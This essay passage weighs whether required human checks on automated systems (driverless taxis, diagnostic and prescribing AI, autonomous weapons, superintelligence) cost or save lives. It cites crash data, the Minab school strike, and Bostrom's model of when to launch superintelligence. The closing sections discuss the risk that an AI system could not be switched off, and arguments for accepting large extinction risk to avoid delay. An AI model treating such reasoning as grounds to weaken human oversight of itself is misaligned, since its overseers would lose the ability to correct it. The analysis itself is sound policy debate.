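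The October hearing described in *‘Attack on our way of life’* (Cristantiello, 2025) gives the fullest account of the safety argument. Abby O'Brien, a paramedic and Teamsters member, worried that driverless cars might freeze in place or fail to give way to ambulances, especially in a Boston winter. Two months later, many Waymos did freeze during a power cut in San Francisco and blocked major junctions. An operator in each car could have driven it out of the way. If a patient dies because an ambulance arrives late, the death won't appear in any table of Waymo's crashes, so supporters of human oversight can also point to unseen victims.

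On the other side, a director of Mothers Against Drunk Driving spoke about the deaths that driverless cars might prevent, and the head of a centre for blind people said human drivers routinely refuse to carry blind passengers. Waymo's representative, Matthew Walsh, called the ordinance "an unprecedented ban", although its text allows the taxis to run with an operator. Mayor Frey later made the same complaint in Minneapolis.

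Employing a safety operator doesn't guarantee that anyone is watching the road. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's operator was looking at her phone. It is hard for anyone to stay alert through long stretches when nothing goes wrong, so an operator is likely to be more useful for moving a stranded car than for braking half a second before a collision.

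The councillors did not vote that October. The committee's chair, Gabriela Coletta Zapata, said the text needed more work first, according to Claims Journal (2025). The unions have since won a larger victory at state level. *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026), citing the Boston Globe, reports that in spring 2026 the governor's office dropped a provision that would have legalised driverless taxis across the state, after meeting labour leaders, including those of the App Drivers Union. The union represents more than 70,000 drivers.

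As in Minneapolis, wanting to protect drivers' jobs isn't omission bias. It probably isn't status quo bias either, since the unions would presumably feel the same if the driverless taxis had been running for years.

### Whether the rule would kill anyone

A city can estimate the number of lives involved. Suppose driverless taxis would cover 20 million miles a year in Boston. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about one death every four years over that distance, and cars that were 80 per cent safer would cause one every 20 years. The rule would then lead to one extra death every five years, and a larger number of injuries. If such cars did all the driving in the United States, they would prevent about 30,000 deaths a year. Most of the deaths from delay therefore depend on what happens to driverless cars nationally, and a single city's rule matters chiefly if other cities copy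 it or if it slows the whole industry.

Zipper rejects the claim that such rules are, in his summary, "effectively killing people". He first points to gaps in the evidence, then argues that even if each trip were safer, total crashes might rise, because people would travel more by car if they could work or sleep on the way, and the taxis would add empty miles between passengers. If driverless cars were 20 per cent safer and total driving grew by 30 per cent, crashes would rise by 4 per cent (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04).

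The arithmetic is right, but it applies only to cars much less safe than Waymo's appear to be. If cars have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile, total mileage would have to grow more than fivefold before the number of those crashes rose. The objection therefore matters only if Waymo's figures are badly wrong or other companies' cars are much less safe, which means it adds less reason to doubt the evidence than it seems to.

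Zipper's last argument is that other measures would save lives more cheaply, such as devices that stop drivers from speeding, limits on the size of cars, traffic cameras and safer street design. Helsinki and Oslo have each gone a year without a pedestrian or cyclist dying, and neither has any driverless taxis. This is a good reason not to centre road safety policy on driverless cars, but it is a weak defence of the Boston rule, because a city can build roundabouts and also allow driverless taxis. Zipper accepts that governments can pursue many of these measures together. He fears that politicians will use the promise of driverless cars as an excuse to put off unpopular decisions about roads, and that kind of delay could also lead to deaths.

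### California closes the freeways to Waymo

Waymo began taking passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. On 18 May 2026, some of its cars drove into active construction zones. California restricted the service, and Waymo paused freeway rides across the country. In June, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars to stop them from driving into construction zones, TechCrunch reported. It gradually resumed freeway rides from late July.

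The correction failed. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that on 5 November three Waymos entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident on Highway 280, a Waymo seemed to try to get past Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, and a driver's video of it spread on social media.

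On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on freeways. A DMV spokesman told KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people and equipment were at work. The ban became public six days later and will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, quotes the company as stressing that there were no injuries or collisions near the Burlingame roadworks. Waymo also told Sataua that there were none in the recent incidents as a whole.

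The order applies only in California, but Waymo again stopped freeway rides everywhere, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It still provides more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets. It has gone back to a human check on freeways, where it continues to test with specialists behind the wheel.

Critics can fairly complain that a regulator shut down a service that had injured nobody in these incidents and whose operator has a much better crash record than the human drivers who will replace it. Some passengers will now ride with those drivers. Others will take a Waymo on ordinary streets, which generally have more deaths per mile than freeways. The DMV's statement mentions the workers the cars might have hit but not the people the ban might put at risk.

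But the crash record provides little evidence that the cars are safe on freeways. Zipper wrote that most of Waymo's miles had been on streets with limits of 35 miles an hour or less, and the company had been carrying passengers on California's freeways for only a year, with a long interruption. An average over 270 million miles can look excellent even if the cars handle one uncommon situation badly. Three cars made the same mistake in the same place, as one would expect if they shared a fault. Road workers also never agreed to take part in the experiment.

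By a rough estimate, the ban risks few lives if it is short. Suppose the cars would have driven 50 million freeway miles in a year. At the national death rate, even perfect cars would have saved at most about 0.6 lives over that distance, or 0.16 in three months. A three-month ban would therefore save lives on balance if there were more than about a one-in-six chance that a Waymo would otherwise kill a worker in that time. Nobody knows whether the chance was that high. If it was one in a hundred, the ban may do slightly more harm than good. The ban would put more lives at risk if Waymo took years to satisfy the DMV.

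A simple explanation for the decision is that the DMV had allowed a fix, seen it fail, and feared that the next car to enter a closure would hit someone. Neither omission bias nor status quo bias explains it well, since both favoured leaving the cars on the freeways. The public's harsher judgement of machines may have added to the pressure.

These events are also relevant to the critics' claim that wrongful approvals correct themselves. A dangerous fault came to light before it had killed anybody, because a car in a closed lane is easy to see and film. Regulators could then withdraw one part of the permit and leave the rest in place. This supports letting such cars on the road early, but it equally supports keeping officials who can take them off, since Waymo's own correction in the summer had not been enough.

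### When a doctor checks a better machine

In medicine the human check is usually a doctor who reads the machine's advice and makes the final decision. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh and colleagues, 2024) tested this arrangement with 50 American doctors and a set of difficult written cases. Half the doctors could consult GPT-4, then a leading AI model, and half used only their ordinary reference sources. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points more than the doctors without it.

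The doctors gained almost nothing from having GPT-4 at hand, even though it diagnosed the cases better than they did. This result counts against the assumption that a person and a machine together must do better than either alone, and companies have since replaced GPT-4 with much stronger models. But the researchers had already selected and written down the facts of each case. A doctor in a clinic has to gather them by questioning and examining the patient. A high score for reasoning about a case also does not establish that patients would live longer.

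An accurate machine is hard for a doctor to check well. Suppose it is right in 92 cases out of 100 and the doctor catches half of its eight errors, which corrects four cases. If she also wrongly overrules more than four of its 92 correct answers, or about one in 23, the patients would have done better with the machine alone. As the machine becomes more accurate, she has fewer errors to catch and more correct answers that she could wrongly overrule.

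Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, found this pattern well beyond medicine. They combined 106 experiments and concluded that people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI, and to do harm when the AI was better. A rule requiring a human check might therefore save lives this year but cause deaths after the next few improvements to the machine.

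Studies that changed how the work is divided have had better results. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women, AI sorted the scans by risk, and one radiologist read most of them while two read the most suspicious, instead of two reading every scan as usual. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that this method found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, with 44 per cent less reading. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so the number of lives saved is less certain. At least one radiologist read every scan, so the trial didn't test screening without radiologists.

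In another arrangement, the machine checks the human's work. At 15 clinics in Nairobi, software from OpenAI and the clinics' operator, Penda Health, read clinicians' notes during visits and warned them of possible mistakes. Korom and colleagues (2025) found that clinicians with the software made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. The clinicians kept the final say, but using the software to catch their own errors may be easier than catching the software's errors.

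Doctors may also become worse at checking as they get used to AI help. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. Before the centres adopted it, doctors found growths that can turn into cancer in 28 per cent of patients. Afterwards, they found them in 22 per cent of the patients they examined without AI. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall. If the loss of skill is real, a hospital that relies on doctors to catch the machine's mistakes will need them to keep practising without it.

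### Prescriptions without a signature

Utah has gone further than any of these studies by removing the doctor from one routine decision. In January 2026 the state began a trial in which an AI system from Doctronic can renew prescriptions without a doctor's signature. The trial covers about 190 common medicines and excludes drugs with a high risk of abuse, such as opioids. Doctors review the first 250 renewals for each class of medicine, and after that the system can work alone.

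This is a human check with an end date, much like the restricted licence that Brian Williamson suggested for driverless cars. It will expose a system that often makes mistakes, but it is less good at finding rare ones. If 250 renewals pass without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. For a class of medicine with 100,000 renewals a year, that would mean up to 1,200 errors a year. These would matter less if the system had renewed a skin cream for too long than if it had missed a dangerous combination of heart drugs.

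Before the trial, Doctronic reported that its system had chosen the same treatment as doctors in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent-care cases. Agreement with doctors is a sensible minimum, but it can't show that the system is safer than they are, because any case in which the system was right and the doctor wrong would count against it. It also doesn't measure the main benefit Utah hopes for, which is that fewer people will run out of medicine while they wait for an appointment. To measure this, the state would have to compare missed doses and hospital admissions among patients who use the system with those among similar patients who still need a signature. That comparison would include a stroke after a week without blood-pressure pills, which a review of the system's mistakes would miss.

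## Whether lethal force fits the comparison

Some philosophers and lawyers make an argument about weapons similar to the one critics of safety operators make about taxis. They say that soldiers kill civilians by mistake and a machine might make fewer mistakes, so a rule that keeps people in charge of every strike could lead to more deaths.

### The case for letting weapons choose

Bradley Strawser defended drones on the principle that a state fighting a just war should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary risk of death. In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Erich Riesen extends this principle to psychological harm and to moral risk, meaning the risk of becoming guilty of a wrongful killing. An autonomous weapon that obeyed the laws of war only as reliably as the average drone crew would still spare the crew both, so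 he thinks a state would have strong reasons to use it.

Riesen also points out that a robot has no life to lose, so an army could make it wait until it was more certain of its target, or use nonlethal force where that would be too dangerous for soldiers. A frightened soldier may shoot a householder who keeps a gun for protection, while a machine might destroy only the gun. He admits that this applies equally to remotely controlled weapons, so it is no reason to stop a person in a distant bunker from approving each shot.

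Riesen's argument about guilt does bear on human checks. He imagines a strike that would kill three terrorists and three civilians, and asks whether one commander or a panel of eleven should decide. He prefers the panel even if both are equally likely to be right, because a large burden of guilt on one person is worse than small burdens on many. Autonomous weapons would similarly spread the blame for mistakes among designers, testers and regulators. But people who expect only a small share of the blame may take less care. Riesen sees this danger for drone pilots and replies that it can't affect a machine's behaviour, which is true once the machine is in the air. But the people who test the machine and decide where to send it could still be less careful.

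In *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Dombrovszki (2021) accuses philosophers of a double standard for welcoming driverless cars but rejecting autonomous weapons, although either could malfunction or be hacked. A faulty car might hit a crowd, whereas he expects the weapons to operate only in militarised zones, where a fault would harm combatants. He also thinks telling a soldier from a civilian is no harder than driving through a city, where a car has to read a police officer's hand signals and allow for drivers who break the rules. He accepts that whether either machine reduces harm is a question for evidence.

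The comparison leaves out an important difference, which is that pedestrians want cars to see them, while fighters may want to look like civilians. Dombrovszki mentions deception in a footnote but then says everyone has an interest in keeping combatants and civilians distinct, which isn't true of a guerrilla hiding in a crowd. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) describes a test in which eight US Marines tried to get past a system trained to recognise Marines. All eight went undetected by turning somersaults, crouching beneath a cardboard box or, in one case, pretending to be a fir tree.

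Dombrovszki's complaint was fairer in 2021, when neither technology had much of a track record. Driverless cars now have one, so someone who accepts them but still doubts autonomous weapons may be holding both to the same standard of evidence.

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that opponents of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, and controls fear and anger. Decades of psychological research suggest that no such soldier exists, least of all in combat. Heller believes machines will eventually comply with the laws of war better than people do.

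In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former Ranger officer, recalls a firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009, when radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos would have welcomed software that flagged contradictions in what he was hearing, and he thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. He still wants a person to decide in close combat, because he doesn't think software can judge whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hurt or planting a bomb.

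Heller is right that machines should be compared with soldiers as they are. But the comparison should also use existing machines, and his claim about what machines will eventually do is a forecast.

### When both choices kill

A regulator who holds back a drug leaves patients to be harmed by a disease, but an army that rejects an autonomous weapon usually goes on fighting with people choosing the targets, so its own missiles kill the civilians who die under human oversight.

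Suppose 100 civilians a year die when people choose the targets and 60 would die if a machine did. With taxis, an official who gave extra weight *w* to deaths that followed from her approval compared 60*w* with 100. In war the state causes the deaths either way, so the comparison is between 60*w* and 100*w*, and the machine's figure is lower whatever the value of *w*. Omission bias therefore can't explain why a state would keep the human check, and the doing–allowing distinction can't justify keeping it.

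An individual official might still feel more responsible for a weapon she had approved than for the mistakes of soldiers she had never met. Status quo bias might also favour the check in an army where people have always pulled the trigger. Or people may judge machines more harshly, as they did in the experiments on car crashes. Critics who want to allege a bias here would do better to allege this harsher judgment of machines. The journalist Reed Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, compares the dispute directly with the one over driverless cars and predicts that the public will see civilian deaths from automation differently even if autonomous weapons prove safer overall.

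The comparison with medicine works better when the weapon protects people from an enemy attack. Warships carry automatic guns such as the Phalanx to defend themselves at close range. If a rule required a sailor to approve each shot and she was too slow, an incoming missile could kill the crew. The rule would have left them exposed to an existing danger, as delaying a drug leaves patients exposed to a disease. The Red Cross's proposed rules would restrict weapons like the Phalanx without banning them all.

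Unlike a taxi regulator, a commander also has the option to hold fire. Suppose a machine proposes 1,000 strikes, of which 60 would hit civilians, and a person must approve each one. If she approves everything, all 60 go ahead, but if she stops half of them, only 30 do. She may also wrongly stop 200 lawful strikes, but no civilian dies directly as a result. Wrongly vetoing a strike spares somebody's life, whereas a doctor who wrongly overrules a machine may harm her patient.

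If a human overseer vetoes a strike, the person she spares may go on to kill, which could seriously harm her own side's soldiers. But as long as the machine proposes the same strikes either way, her veto can't directly add to the civilians the army kills. Critics of required oversight can more easily show that a machine chooses targets better than people do by themselves than show that it does better without a human veto.

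### Who the unseen victims would be

The first group of possible victims is civilians whom people mistake for fighters. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of the incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan. In 2015 an American strike on a medical facility there killed at least 42 people, and in August 2021 another killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Crootof blames both strikes partly on confirmation bias, because operators read ambiguous information as evidence that they had found a legitimate target. If a machine misidentified people half as often and nothing else changed, incidents of civilian harm would fall by a quarter, though nobody could identify which civilians it had saved.

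Automation lets an army strike more often, so the number of strikes would probably rise. If a machine kills 40 per cent fewer civilians per strike, total civilian deaths still rise once the army carries out more than 1.67 times as many strikes. The corresponding threshold for Waymo's injury crashes was more than five times as much driving, and demand for taxi rides limits how far the cars drive. An air force with a long list of possible targets has no similar limit. Albergotti, who is sympathetic to automation, warns that it could "make deadly errors at scale". But extra strikes might also end a war sooner. A lower error rate per strike therefore doesn't settle whether fewer civilians would die over a whole war.

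Soldiers are the second group. An army that keeps people near the fighting when machines could replace them exposes them to enemy fire, and it can't excuse this by saying that the enemy did the shooting. Remotely controlled drones already remove much of the danger. Autonomy adds protection mainly where an operator would react too slowly or where the enemy can cut the radio link. Riesen notes that a fully autonomous weapon needs no link once it is in use. Although a soldier's death is easy to see, it is hard to tell whether a machine would have prevented it.

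Autonomous weapons might also lead to deaths by making it easier for governments to use force. Heller considers this the most persuasive objection to the weapons, and thinks those who raise it understate it. They usually say that a government will go to war more readily if it expects to lose fewer soldiers. Heller adds that it may also go to war more readily if it expects to kill fewer civilians. A weapon's humane features could therefore help cause a war.

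All three defenders reply that the same could be said of other weapons. Heller thinks it is really an objection to modern warfare, since most weapons of the past century made fighting easier in this way. Riesen wants evidence that autonomous weapons would differ from earlier technology. Dombrovszki says anyone who makes the objection should oppose nearly all new military technology, even for defence. These replies may show that some opponents are inconsistent, but if drones made some wars more likely, the deaths in those wars still have to be counted.

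If each war killed 40 per cent fewer people, governments would have to fight about 67 per cent more wars of the same size before total deaths rose. That would be a large increase, though a single major war could outweigh many small ones. Easier intervention might also save lives, for instance by stopping a genocide. The victims of any additional wars would be statistical, because nobody could prove that the government would have kept the peace if war had meant risking more soldiers. Anyone who invokes the invisible graveyard against human checks on weapons has to consider these deaths too.

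### Whether only a person may decide to kill

Some opponents would reject autonomous weapons even if they saved lives. Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that human judgement is part of what makes a system of justice, and that "justice itself cannot be delegated to automated processes". On this view, a machine would have no authority to kill anyone even if it identified every target correctly.

Heller replies that a weapon carries out rules people gave it and makes no decisions itself. Whenever it kills, the people who determined what it would target have decided to kill. He is right that a person always makes a decision somewhere, but that person has approved a category of target, perhaps months earlier, and has not considered the individual who dies. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, thought a person should make a new decision each time. He and Heller disagree over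 whether a general decision made in advance is enough.

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, doubt that Asaro's kind of argument can separate machines from soldiers. If programmers tell a weapon to attack only lawful targets, it is hard to see how their decision differs morally from a soldier's decision to fire at coordinates from a remote command centre. They offer a different argument and, for its sake, accept that autonomous weapons may be more precise than people and better at following the law.

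Shany and Shereshevsky argue that the laws of war permit soldiers to kill enemy combatants but don't oblige them to. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell could lawfully have shot him, but he didn't feel like shooting at someone so visibly "a fellow-creature". Shany and Shereshevsky value this freedom to hold back, whether from compassion, morality or an impulse that nobody can explain. They argue that autonomous weapons would systematically use all the force that the law allows. They therefore want a person to be able to intervene during the attack itself, even if this doesn't reduce harm.

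One strength of the argument is that it includes deaths that a count of civilian casualties leaves out. Suppose a machine cut civilian deaths from 100 to 60 but killed 50 enemy soldiers whom humans would have spared. Total deaths would rise by ten, even though the machine followed the law better.

But no one knows how often soldiers show such mercy, and Orwell's story is only an anecdote. Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge the objection that anger and cruelty also lead soldiers to kill unlawfully. An army could program a weapon to hold fire more often than the law requires, which would save some of the same people, though without the last-minute change of heart they value. If they want to preserve a soldier's freedom to relent for its own sake, they need to say how many civilian lives it is worth. There is also less of that freedom to protect when the person who fires never sees the target,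 as with a cruise missile launched from a ship.

Even so, this is a reason for a human check that has nothing to do with omission bias or whose deaths are visible. Campaigners have made some progress towards a legal requirement, but the international instrument that countries agreed to work on at the UN talks in November 2026 may not be legally binding.

### Approvals that stopped nothing

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike destroyed a primary school in Minab. A UN mission put the death toll at 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In July, Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) attributed the attack to at least one American missile and noted that the US government had not directly accepted blame. As of late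 October, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry.

The school stood on a site that American intelligence had classified as an Iranian naval facility. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed changes there in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the military's official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Analysts reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the entry.

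Commanders had another chance to catch the error. Egypt Independent, citing CNN, reports that critical databases warned that intelligence about possible targets was badly out of date, and that commanders bypassed the warnings. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

AI's contribution is less clear. Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts in March, and he thought AI would have been unlikely to make the same mistake, since even an internet search could have revealed the school. Officials also told reporters that an AI-assisted mapping system was unlikely to have caused the error, according to Just Security. But EconoTimes cites a later Bloomberg report that Maven, the Pentagon's AI-assisted targeting software, had recommended the site as a target. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a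 person had made the final decision.

Minab can serve critics of human checks as an example of people killing civilians through carelessness, and opponents of automation as an example of AI speeding up a disaster. It is poor evidence for removing the human check, because an autonomous weapon with the same database would have attacked the same building. It is equally poor evidence that human approval makes a strike safe, because the people who approved this one relied on the same outdated information and depended for warnings on the databases they were supposed to be supervising.

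The number of targets made careful checking harder. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, reports that the school was one of 1,000 targets that American forces struck on the first day, with Maven's help. Checking each target for an hour would have taken 125 people one eight-hour shift. That is a lot of work for one day, but very little for a military that had had the site in its records for years. Crootof writes that under the previous administration the Pentagon had hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm. They had other duties too, but with that many staff a serious check was probably feasible. Current and former staff told ProPublica that the Pentagon had cut the programme deeply by the time of the strike.

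Other approvals have failed in similar ways. Keating cites a *+972 Magazine* report that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that identified people to bomb in Gaza, despite evidence that it was wrong up to 10 per cent of the time. At that rate, approving 1,000 recommendations without looking would authorise up to 100 mistaken attacks. In 1988 the combat system on an American warship, the USS Vincennes, labelled an Iranian airliner as a fighter jet. The crew shot it down despite having data that contradicted the label, killing 290 civilians.

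Human checks sometimes work. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false, and did not alert his superiors. A check that prevents one nuclear war in a century could be worth having even if it catches nothing else. But Petrov doubted the warning, and an officer who has to approve hundreds of targets a day has little time for doubt. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

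### Why nobody can compare the error rates

Comparing weapons the way researchers compare cars would require the number of civilians killed per strike, with and without a human check, in similar conditions. Even the figures for strikes decided by people are unreliable. New York Times reporters who visited the sites of a sample of American air strikes found hundreds of civilian deaths that the military had not counted. Police usually document fatal car crashes, but an army may never learn who was inside a building it destroyed from the air.

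There is even less information about machines working alone. Heller lists several recent wars in which fighters used weapons with a fully autonomous mode, but he says it is unclear whether two drones used in Ukraine, the Russian Lancet and the Ukrainian Punisher, have ever operated without human supervision. Militaries would also tend to use such weapons first in the easiest places, such as the open sea, so a low error rate there would be weak evidence of how they would perform in cities. And an enemy who learned what a weapon looked for could change his behaviour, which would make past error rates a poor guide to future ones.

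The critics' first premise, that the machine alone causes fewer deaths, is therefore unproved for weapons that choose human targets, and so is the opposite claim. An official who asks for evidence before removing human oversight can appeal to the value of waiting, but only if somebody is collecting that evidence in the meantime.

### A military system whose saves can be counted

The American military has one automated system with a clear record of saving lives, but it isn't a weapon. Fighter pilots sometimes black out during hard turns or lose their sense of direction, and fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 per cent of F-16 deaths to such crashes. The system compares the aircraft's position with a digital map of the terrain and pulls it up if a crash is imminent, without waiting for the pilot's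 approval, which an unconscious pilot couldn't give.

The laboratory credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from F-16 maker Lockheed Martin, counts 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Edwards Air Force Base, where test pilots flew the system, had projected that it would save 10 people and 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining life. Both counts exceed that forecast for people but remain below it for aircraft.

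Pilots might have had the system sooner. According to Asia Times, engineers developed it in the 1990s, but early versions had problems with their data, and a redesign lasted from 2003 to 2010. Edwards expected about 640 aircraft to have it by spring 2014, but the Air Force didn't start installing it until that September. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that two F-16 pilots, Matthew LaCourse and William Dubois, then died in separate crashes of this kind on 6 November and 1 December.

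By July 2020 the system had saved 11 pilots, or nearly two a year. If the 2010 version was ready and the Air Force could have installed it at once, about seven pilots died because of the four-year delay. Counting from the 1990s would give a much higher figure, but that would mean blaming the Air Force for holding back a version that didn't yet work properly. The same difficulty in choosing a start date arose with beta-blockers. The delay also seems to have come more from engineering and installation than from anyone insisting that a pilot approve each manoeuvre.

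The saves can be counted because each involves a particular aircraft on course to hit the ground and a pilot who survived. A weapon that correctly holds its fire leaves no such record, since nobody knows whether a soldier in its place would have fired. The collision system also has a simpler task than a weapon because nobody is trying to disguise the ground, and an unnecessary pull-up usually does no more than annoy the pilot.

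## Whether the argument extends to superhuman AI

Some people apply the argument against delay to superintelligence, meaning AI that would be substantially better than people at every kind of thinking. If such a system could cure most diseases, each month without it would lead to millions of deaths. Delaying it would then lead to far more deaths than delaying any drug or car, but a mistake could also kill far more people.

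### From a taxi to a superintelligence

Suppose a critic has shown that driverless taxis kill fewer people than human drivers do, and that safety monitors only keep the taxis off the road. To extend her conclusion to superintelligence, she has to change the example several times, and each change affects a premise of her argument.

A defender of the argument could replace the taxi with a general system that drives, prescribes drugs and runs a power grid. She would then have to show separately for each job that her first premise holds, namely that the machine alone causes fewer deaths.

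Next, she supposes the system is much more capable than the people supervising it. This strengthens her second premise, that the check delays the machine or makes it worse, because overseers who can't follow its reasoning will often overrule it when it is right. But they will also find it harder to tell when it is wrong. If the system designs a drug that no chemist understands, people can judge the drug only by what happens to patients.

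If nobody has built the system yet, the first premise is a forecast. The system has no record like that of Waymo's cars, and good behaviour by weaker systems is only indirect evidence of how it would behave.

Finally, if people might be unable to switch the system off after its release, her fourth premise, that nothing favours the check except the invisibility of its victims, becomes very hard to defend. The value of waiting depends on *L*, the number of people a fault would kill before anyone could stop it. *L* might be 2,000 for taxis and the entire human population for a superintelligence.

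The third premise, that people who impose a delay are responsible for the deaths that follow, changes least when the argument is extended to superhuman AI. Marc Andreessen relies on it when he calls such deaths a form of murder. An official who held back a real cure for cancer would bear serious responsibility, whether a chemist or a machine had found it.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Nick Bostrom, who devised the reversal test with Toby Ord and whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* warned that AI might destroy humanity, gives the most careful version of the argument. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) rejects the common comparison of building superintelligence to Russian roulette and compares it instead to risky surgery on a patient with severe heart disease. She might die during surgery, but without it she can expect to live only a few more months. She might do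 better to wait for a more skilful surgeon, as long as the disease doesn't kill her first.

In this comparison, everyone alive is the patient. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that everyone dies if nobody builds it. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, from disease, ageing and other causes.

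A day's delay would cause 170,000 deaths only if superintelligence would prevent every one of them, so the figure is an upper limit. Clinical trials and treating billions of people would also take time. That lag does little to support the case for delay, because if cures arrive five years after launch, launching a year later still postpones them by a year.

### Why a 97 per cent risk can raise life expectancy

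Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 more years to live on average. With superintelligence, medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, which gives an average of 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

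(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever the risk *x* is below about 97 per cent. At a risk of 96 per cent, everyone would almost certainly die, yet the average would be 56 years because there would be a 4 per cent chance of living about 1,400 years.

If superintelligence added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the limit would fall to one in three. That is still above most experts' estimates. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent, and between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe such as permanent loss of human control. At a 5 per cent risk of extinction, launching would raise life expectancy if a successful outcome added little more than two years, so the argument doesn't depend on anyone living for 1,400 years.

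The argument depends on treating deaths from the launch as no worse than deaths from ageing. Suppose someone gives each year of life that the launch destroys *w* times the weight of a year it adds. If success adds 20 years and failure destroys 40, she should oppose the launch once the risk exceeds 20/(20 + 40*w*). That is one in three when *w* is 1, one in five when *w* is 2, and one in eleven when *w* is 5. The last figure is within the range many experts consider possible. But if success adds 1,400 years, even someone with a *w* of 5 should accept a risk of up to 87 per cent. Omission bias, or the moral view it resembles, could therefore explain opposition to launching at a 10 per cent risk only if people expect a fairly modest benefit.

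### How long to wait

Few opponents of an immediate launch want to rule out superintelligence forever. Bostrom therefore considers when it would be best to launch, assuming that safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion each year.

Waiting another year is worthwhile if the fall in risk is greater than the chance of dying in the meantime and missing a successful launch. Suppose the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting lowers it by two percentage points. In Bostrom's model, each person has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during that year, and an immediate launch has an 80 per cent chance of success, so the chance of dying and missing a successful launch is also about 2 per cent. Because the two nearly balance, the best delay is only eight months. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the first year of waiting lowers it by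 five points, while the chance of dying and missing a successful launch is little more than 1 per cent, so the best delay is much longer.

| Yearly cut in risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 50%, with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 29 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

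Both very slow and very fast progress favour an early launch. If research cuts a 50 per cent risk by only a hundredth each year, waiting a year gains half a percentage point and loses more than one. If it cuts the risk by nine-tenths each year, the risk falls to about 1 per cent within two years, and further waiting gains little. Progress at an intermediate speed justifies the longest delays.

Discounting, which gives less weight to benefits further in the future, matters more than the table suggests. At 3 per cent a year, Bostrom's 40 years of present life expectancy are worth about 18 years today, and the 1,400 years expected after a successful launch are worth about 33. The second figure falls from 35 times the first to less than twice. This lowers the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching from 97 per cent to 44 per cent. Bostrom also considers the possibility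 that life after a successful launch would be twice as good, which raises the limit to 72 per cent.

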